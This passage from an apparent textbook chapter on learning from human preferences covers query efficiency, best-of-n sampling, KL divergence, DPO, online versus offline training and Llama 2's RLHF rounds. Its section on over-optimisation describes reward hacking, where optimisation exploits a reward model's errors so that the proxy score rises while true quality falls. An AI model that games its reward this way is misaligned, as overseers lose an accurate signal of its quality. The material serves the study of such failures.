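Doubling the number of features requires four times as many answers to keep the same accuracy. Halving the error with the same number of features also requires four times as many. The bound on a generated policy's shortfall, from the section on generating, is this error times the distance between two policies' features, plus the optimiser error. More answers reduce only the first term, which is proportional to $d/\sqrt T$.

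The actual loss can fall faster. On the quarter circle, a small error in the weights gives a policy close to the ideal, so both factors in the product shrink together and the loss falls as $1/T$ instead of $1/\sqrt T$. If there are only a few distinct policies, a small error may not change the recommendation at all.

The bound that Macuglia and colleagues proved for BRIDGE implies a similar rate, with the average regret per query falling roughly with $1/\sqrt T$.

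A program would need far fewer answers if they were noiseless. With four features and 40 answers, it could halve the range of each weight ten times, leaving an error of about 0.001, compared with 0.13 for noisy answers. A theory that assumes perfect answers can therefore greatly underestimate how many queries a real person would need to answer.

### Asking in batches

People often answer queries in batches, and the program updates its model after each batch. Lee and colleagues used batches of 50 to 200 queries for PEBBLE, and Hu and colleagues used 10 to 100. Batches let a person work without waiting and let several people answer at once, but the program can't use one answer to choose the next query in the same batch.

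When answers are noiseless, choosing all the questions in advance is much less efficient than choosing each one after seeing the previous answer. On the quarter circle, three questions asked one after another divide the range of possible ideals into eight parts, because each question can split whatever range remains. Three questions chosen in advance divide it into only four parts, and the program would have to ask seven to get eight.

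When answers are noisy, asking queries in batches instead of one at a time requires far fewer extra queries than it does when answers are exact. The information in an answer depends mostly on the features of the two options, which are known in advance, so the program can choose a batch that covers all $d$ directions evenly without any answers. It still needs a rough estimate of the weights, because a pair with an obvious winner provides little information.

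The pairs within a batch must also differ from each other. A program that takes the 50 most uncertain pairs may ask 50 versions of the same question. The pool-based score from El Hasnaouy and colleagues only partly prevents this, because it measures a pair's distance from pairs the person has already judged, not from the other pairs in the batch.

### Using old answers from an unreliable source

A program may also start with earlier answers, perhaps from a less careful rater. If that rater has the same preferences but half the $\beta$, each answer about a near-tie carries a quarter as much information, so 100 old answers are worth about 25 new ones. The program can weight the old answers accordingly if the difference in $\beta$ is known.

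Old answers can't replace new ones about features they never covered, such as lane changes in the earlier example, so the program should use its new queries to ask about those features.

Answers from a rater whose preferences differ from the user's are more harmful than noisy answers. Suppose the program has 100 old answers from a rater whose ideal is at 50° and 20 new answers from the user, whose ideal is at 40°, all comparing the policies at 0° and 90°. If it treats all 120 answers as the user's, it estimates the ideal at about 48°, for a loss of 0.010. With the 20 new answers alone, the expected loss is about 0.0007. More old answers would make the estimate more precise but move it closer to 50°.

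### Where real people depart from the theory

The error formula assumes that the person's utility is a fixed weighted sum of known features, that each answer is independent, and that mistakes are common only when two options are close. But people also make mistakes on easy questions, for example by pressing the wrong button. If 10 per cent of answers are reversed at random, as with *B-Pref*'s Mistake teacher, near-ties require 1.6 times as many answers for the same accuracy, even if the program knows the rate of mistakes. Pairs in which the better option would otherwise win 95 per cent of the time require about four times as many. A program that doesn't allow for such mistakes will do worse, because it treats a slip on an easy question as strong evidence of an unusual preference.

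The formula also assumes that every query produces a choice. If a person can't decide on 60 per cent of the pairs, as happened with the hardest pairs in the study by Kadokawa and colleagues, 100 queries produce only 40 choices. The undecided answers show that the options are close in utility, but a program that discards them loses that information.

Preferences can also change. Someone who has only seen a robot stumble may be delighted when it stays upright, and start to care about its gait only after it walks. If the user's ideal moves from 50° to 40° after the first 100 answers, those answers harm the estimate as much as the other rater's answers do. The program could count recent answers more heavily, but it would then have fewer useful answers and estimate the weights less precisely.

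## Language models: choosing among answers or training a new policy

A language model is a policy that takes a prompt as its situation and responds with a written answer. It repeatedly draws the next piece of text at random from probabilities it computes, so it can answer the same prompt differently each time. A preference query usually shows a person two answers to one prompt and asks which is better.

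Developers use these comparisons in three ways. They can select a policy by comparing finished models and keeping the one that people prefer. They can select an answer by sampling several from a model and using a reward model to pick one. Or they can generate a policy by training the model on the preferences.

### Comparing finished models

Meta's report *Llama 2* (2023) includes a comparison of the first kind. For each of about 4,000 prompts, three human raters compared an answer from Meta's largest chat model, which has 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), with one from a version of OpenAI's ChatGPT. Meta's model won 36 per cent of the comparisons, tied 31.5 per cent and lost the rest.

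Excluding ties, Llama 2 won about 53 per cent of the comparisons. By the Hoeffding rule from the section on selecting, confirming such a small lead takes about 2,800 non-tied answers, roughly what 4,000 prompts yield at that rate of ties. The raters also agreed with each other less when the models were close. The prompt set contained no coding or reasoning tasks, so the result applies only to prompts similar to those tested.

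Having people judge every candidate would be expensive, so Meta's researchers used reward models to choose among versions within each round of development and asked people to judge only the major ones.

### Best-of-n sampling

A reward model can also choose between single answers. Best-of-n sampling works as follows:

1. Collect human comparisons and fit a reward model to them.
2. For a new prompt, draw $n$ answers independently from an existing model, called the *base model* or reference policy.
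3. Score each answer with the reward model.
4. Return the answer with the highest score and discard the others.

Only step 1 requires people. The base model never changes, but the whole procedure behaves like a new policy, because it gives high-scoring answers more often than the base model does. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive its probabilities. Let $F(y)$ be the chance that a random draft scores no higher than answer $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the chance that it scores strictly lower. If no two answers have the same score, the procedure returns $y$ with probability

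$$\pi_n(y)=F(y)^n-F^-(y)^n.$$

If the base model writes its highest-scoring answer 1 per cent of the time, best-of-16 returns that answer 15 per cent of the time ($1-0.99^{16}$). Beirami and colleagues also prove that best-of-n beats a single fresh draft at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time (94 per cent for 16 drafts). The champion rule has the same expected quantile after 15 noiseless queries. However, best-of-n chooses answers with a reward model, which may be wrong.

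Researchers measure how far the new policy $\pi$ has moved from the base model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=E_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

It is zero if the two policies are identical. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. For best-of-n, the divergence is at most

$$\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

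Many papers had treated this bound as the exact value. Beirami and colleagues disprove this with a model that gives one of two answers with equal probability. As $n$ grows, best-of-n almost always returns the better answer. The divergence never exceeds $\log 2$ (0.69 nats), but the bound grows without limit. The bound is nearly exact when the drafts are unlikely to include duplicates.

| Drafts | Largest possible divergence, in nats | Average quality of the best draft, in standard deviations above the mean | Chance of drafting an answer that the base model gives once in 10,000 tries |
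|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.0 | 0.04% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.8 | 0.16% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.5 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.2 | 9.5% |

The third column assumes that quality follows a bell curve and that the scorer is perfect. The best draft's lead over the average then grows only about as fast as $\sqrt{2\log n}$, a standard result that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies to best-of-n.

The last column shows the main limitation of best-of-n. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) explains that best-of-n can return only answers the base model has drafted, so whether it finds a rare one depends on that answer's base probability and the number of draws. If a good answer requires ten unusual choices in a row, it can be as hard to find with best-of-n as the ten-threshold tree for PotholeWorld was with random sampling.

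### Training on preferences

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The usual aim is to maximise

$$E_{y\sim\pi}[\hat r(y)]-\lambda\,D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward model and $\lambda$ sets a penalty for moving away from the base model. The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of answers on which the reward model is likely to be accurate. The best possible policy for this objective is

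$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\hat r(y)/\lambda}.$$

If answer A scores 2 points higher than answer B and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the odds of giving A instead of B are $e^4$ (about 55) times those in the base model.

An answer with zero probability in the base model also has zero probability here, so in theory training and best-of-n are quite similar. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that, under certain conditions, they become practically the same as answers get longer if $n$ is about $e^K$ for a divergence of $K$ nats.

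However, choosing among answers takes far more drafts than using a trained model, which needs only one per prompt. By the formula above, choosing takes about 60,000 drafts per prompt to reach 10 nats and over a billion to reach 20. Reinforcement learning can also approach a rare answer in stages, much as mutation found the ten thresholds one at a time. Once training has made a partly improved answer common, further improvements to it turn up more often.

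*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It starts from the formula for the best policy and solves it for the reward:

$$\hat r(y)=\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\text{constant}.$$

The constant is the same for all answers to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences in reward, so the constant cancels. The predicted chance that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ becomes

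$$\sigma\!\left(\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}-\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y_2)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Training adjusts the policy until these predictions fit the stored answers. If the policy has made $y_1$ twice as likely as before and $y_2$ half as likely, and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the prediction is 67 per cent. The policy thus serves as its own preference model.

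### Over-optimisation

A search for high scores also finds the reward model's mistakes, as the section on generating described. True quality rises with the score at first, but if the search continues, it levels off and then falls while the score keeps rising. This is *over-optimisation*, a form of reward hacking.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people to label 100,000 pairs of answers without noise. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of those labels. They then used best-of-n or reinforcement learning to optimise language models from the GPT-3 series for proxy score, and recorded the gold score.

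They found that two simple curves fit the gold score. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence,

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a'-b'\log d).$$

The coefficients depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using results for up to 1,000 drafts, then tested it on up to 60,000.

The best-of-n curve peaks at $d=a/2b$. For invented values $a=1$ and $b=0.2$, the peak is at $d=2.5$, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 drafts. Half that distance takes about 12 drafts and provides three quarters of the maximum gain. Beyond the peak, further drafts lower the gold score, and at twice the peak distance the gain is gone. The reinforcement learning curve loses all its gain at about 2.7 times its own peak distance.

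Reinforcement learning moved much further from the base model for the same improvement, so Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare different methods. At equal proxy scores, the two methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a slightly higher peak gold score.

More comparisons raised gold scores and reduced over-optimisation. But with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as much data helped substantially, but going over the same data four times did not.

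Independent noise that follows a bell curve can't explain why the gold score falls. If the proxy score is true quality plus such noise, and quality follows a bell curve with the same spread, then quality rises on average by half as much as the proxy score. The gold score can fall only if errors among the highest scores are larger than a bell curve allows, or if errors depend on the kind of answer.

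### How much more data helps

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$ nats, the gain in true quality grows roughly like

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)}.$$

They tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. Their largest dataset had 300,000 comparisons, with 300 pairs of answers for each of 1,000 prompts. The formula explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the results, both for best-of-n and for a method that shifts probability towards high scores.

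When data is the limiting factor, returns diminish very quickly, and going from 2,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the gain by only about 29 per cent. The formula also suggests that the best divergence at which to stop optimising grows with $\log M$, so doubling the data raises it by only about 0.7 nats.

Aouad and colleagues liken the whole process to picking the best of many random draws using noisy comparisons, which would make training on preferences a kind of selecting. But their proof assumes that each answer's quality is independent of the others', so a comparison gives information only about the two answers in it. It also assumes that the choice of pairs doesn't depend on the answers' quality. In their experiments, all the compared answers came from one unchanged model. These conditions exclude interleaving, so the formula is good evidence about fixed datasets but not about repeated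 rounds of questions.

### When best-of-n is close to optimal

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse how many drafts to use. Their answer depends on the reward model's typical error $\varepsilon$ on the base model's drafts, and on the *coverage coefficient* $C$, which measures how much more often a good policy gives its answers than the base model does. If it gives each of them ten times as often, $C$ is 10. For rewards between 0 and 1, leaving out constants and logarithms, they show that best-of-n falls short of the good policy by at most about

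$$\frac{C}{n}+\varepsilon\sqrt n.$$

As the number of drafts grows, the first term falls because the drafts are more likely to include a good answer, and the second rises because they are also more likely to include one that the reward model badly overrates. With $C=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the sum is 0.27 for 50 drafts, 0.19 for 160 and 0.33 for 1,000.

Even with the ideal number of drafts, best-of-n can't always match the best possible method. It can match it, up to a logarithmic factor, if the base model gives *every* answer of the good policy reasonably often, but not if this holds only on average. Huang and colleagues propose a "pessimistic" alternative that limits how much a high score can raise an answer's probability. This keeps a rare answer with a suspiciously high score from dominating, and the guarantee doesn't get worse with more drafts.

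One member of that team later reached a more favourable conclusion about best-of-n. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, point out that well-tuned best-of-n mostly outperformed the more complicated method in practice. They show that best-of-n with the right number of drafts is optimal when success is measured by win rate (how often a judge prefers the new answer to one from the base model) and the reward model's error is measured by how often it picks the wrong one of two answers.

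The two results are compatible because they use different definitions of success. Win rate does not reflect how bad the losing answers are. A system that gives slightly better advice 99 times out of 100 and dangerous advice once has a win rate of 99 per cent, but may have a lower average reward than the base model. Win rate seems the more sensible measure for choosing the better of two harmless summaries, but it may obscure the failures that matter most in medical advice.

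In both analyses, generating too many drafts is harmful. For answers that a program can check, *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) traces this to whether correct or incorrect answers dominate the highest scores. The reward model's scores can't be used to decide when to stop, because the highest score never falls as drafts are added. Finding the right number of drafts therefore requires more human comparisons or another judge that wasn't used to choose the answers.

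### Stored answers or the model's own answers

Training methods also differ in which answers they compare:

| Method | Source of the answers | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Offline training, such as standard DPO | a fixed collection, often from other models | people, before training |
| Online training with a fixed judge | the current model | a preference model fitted to the stored human comparisons |
| Repeated rounds | the latest model | people, again in each round |

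Online training with a fixed judge uses no more human answers than offline training. It generates new behaviour between queries, but nobody asks a person about it. Only repeated rounds of human queries and training are interleaving in the sense of the PASTEL experiments.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared the first two methods in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. As in the study by Gao and colleagues, a large gold model, here with 11 billion parameters, took the place of people. Policies with 770 million parameters learned from the same labels with the same training formula, which is related to DPO. They differed only in whether the pairs came from the stored dataset or from the current policy.

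Online training generally produced better answers than offline training at the same KL divergence. Both methods eventually over-optimised, but online training reached a higher peak in performance on all four datasets, which covered summarising, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. The gap was largest for summarising and helpfulness. Tang and colleagues tried many settings for the offline method and only one for the online method, so the comparison, if anything, favoured offline training.

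### Why online training did better

The advantage of online training is puzzling because sampling from the model adds no information about what people want. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) points out that fitting a preference model can only lose some of that information.

One explanation is coverage, since the model writes a wide range of answers during online training, some of which the stored dataset may lack. Tang and colleagues tested this by saving every pair from an online run, shuffling them, and using them for offline training. The new policy saw the same pairs as the online one but was hardly better than a policy trained offline on the original data, except on general chat. Light shuffling did no harm, so the pairs only need to roughly match the model's current stage of training.

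Better answers in the dataset did not help either. When both answers in each pair came from a strong, fully trained policy, offline training improved only slightly on its starting point. It worked better when at least one answer came from the starting model. Hu and colleagues found a similar advantage for recent clips with simulated robots.

Coverage explains more when the training formula is simpler. When Tang and colleagues trained models only to imitate the winning answer in each pair, the shuffled data worked about as well as online training.

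Swamy and colleagues found the most support for another explanation, that judging answers is often easier than producing them. A preference model only has to learn which answers are good, which may take fairly few comparisons. Reinforcement learning can then search only among policies that such a simple model would rate highly. An offline method has to learn to write good answers directly from the comparisons, which is harder.

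The experiments by Tang and colleagues partly support this. Separate preference models predicted the gold model's choices more accurately than offline policies of the same size did. But offline policies that predicted better did not tend to write better answers. The online policies did worse than chance at predicting choices between the stored answers, yet wrote better answers than the offline policies. Offline training also made the winning answers less likely, but the policies could still rank each pair correctly because training made the losing answers even less likely.

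Online training does not always outperform offline training. *CroCo* (2026) trains language models across several languages. In one of its experiments, offline DPO raised the score by about 0.6 and kept it there, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 of the starting point. *CroCo* attributes this to the reward model, which was external to the policy. Online training repeatedly moved the policy towards whatever the reward model overrated, whereas offline training used the reward model only once, to label the data.

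The results are consistent if the advantage of online training depends on how well the judge can assess the policy's new answers. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the judge had learned from answers similar to the policy's early ones, and it became less accurate as the policy's answers grew less like them. Increasing the policy's size narrowed the gap between online and offline training only slowly. Offline training is usually cheaper and easier to run, according to *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), though it may miss failures that appear only in the model's own answers.

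New human comparisons address the reward model's loss of accuracy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports a study by Wolf and colleagues in which retraining the reward model on updated feedback slowed over-optimisation, though each round improved the policy less than the one before.

### How Meta trained Llama 2

Llama 2, for example, was developed in repeated rounds. Meta's researchers first trained the model on 27,540 example conversations. It often wrote answers as good as the human examples, so they shifted more of their effort to collecting comparisons.

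People then wrote prompts and chose between two answers, usually from different versions of the model. They also rated how much better the chosen answer was. Meta's researchers collected new comparisons every week, 1,418,091 in total, and used them along with public datasets to train one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety.

The researchers produced five successive versions, called RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Until the fourth, they used only *rejection sampling fine-tuning*. The latest model generated several answers to each prompt, and the researchers trained it to imitate the answer that the reward model scored highest. This is best-of-n sampling followed by training, so that the next model can give a similar answer in one attempt. In later versions, they also trained the fine-tuned model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, before sampling again.

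Each round therefore began by selecting answers, but it produced a new policy. Repeating the process also eases the main limit on best-of-n, because each round draws its answers from a better model, and an answer that the first version almost never wrote may be common in the third.

The third version became worse at some tasks, such as composing rhyming lines, because it learned only from answers that the second version had written. The researchers fixed this by including the best answers from all earlier versions.

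They collected new comparisons before each round because a reward model can quickly lose accuracy when the policy starts to write differently. The helpfulness model agreed with people on 81 per cent of the helpfulness comparisons in which one answer was significantly better, but on only 55 per cent of those in which the difference was negligible.

The latest version won more than 60 per cent of comparisons with ChatGPT when GPT-4, another OpenAI model, was the judge, and Meta's own reward models rated it higher still. Human raters gave it only the narrow lead described at the start of this section, but they used a different set of prompts, which may account for some of the gap. The researchers also checked for over-optimisation by scoring the answers with a second reward model, trained on public data, and found no divergence.

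The history can't show how much reinforcement learning added to rejection sampling, because the comparisons, reward models and training method all changed from round to round.
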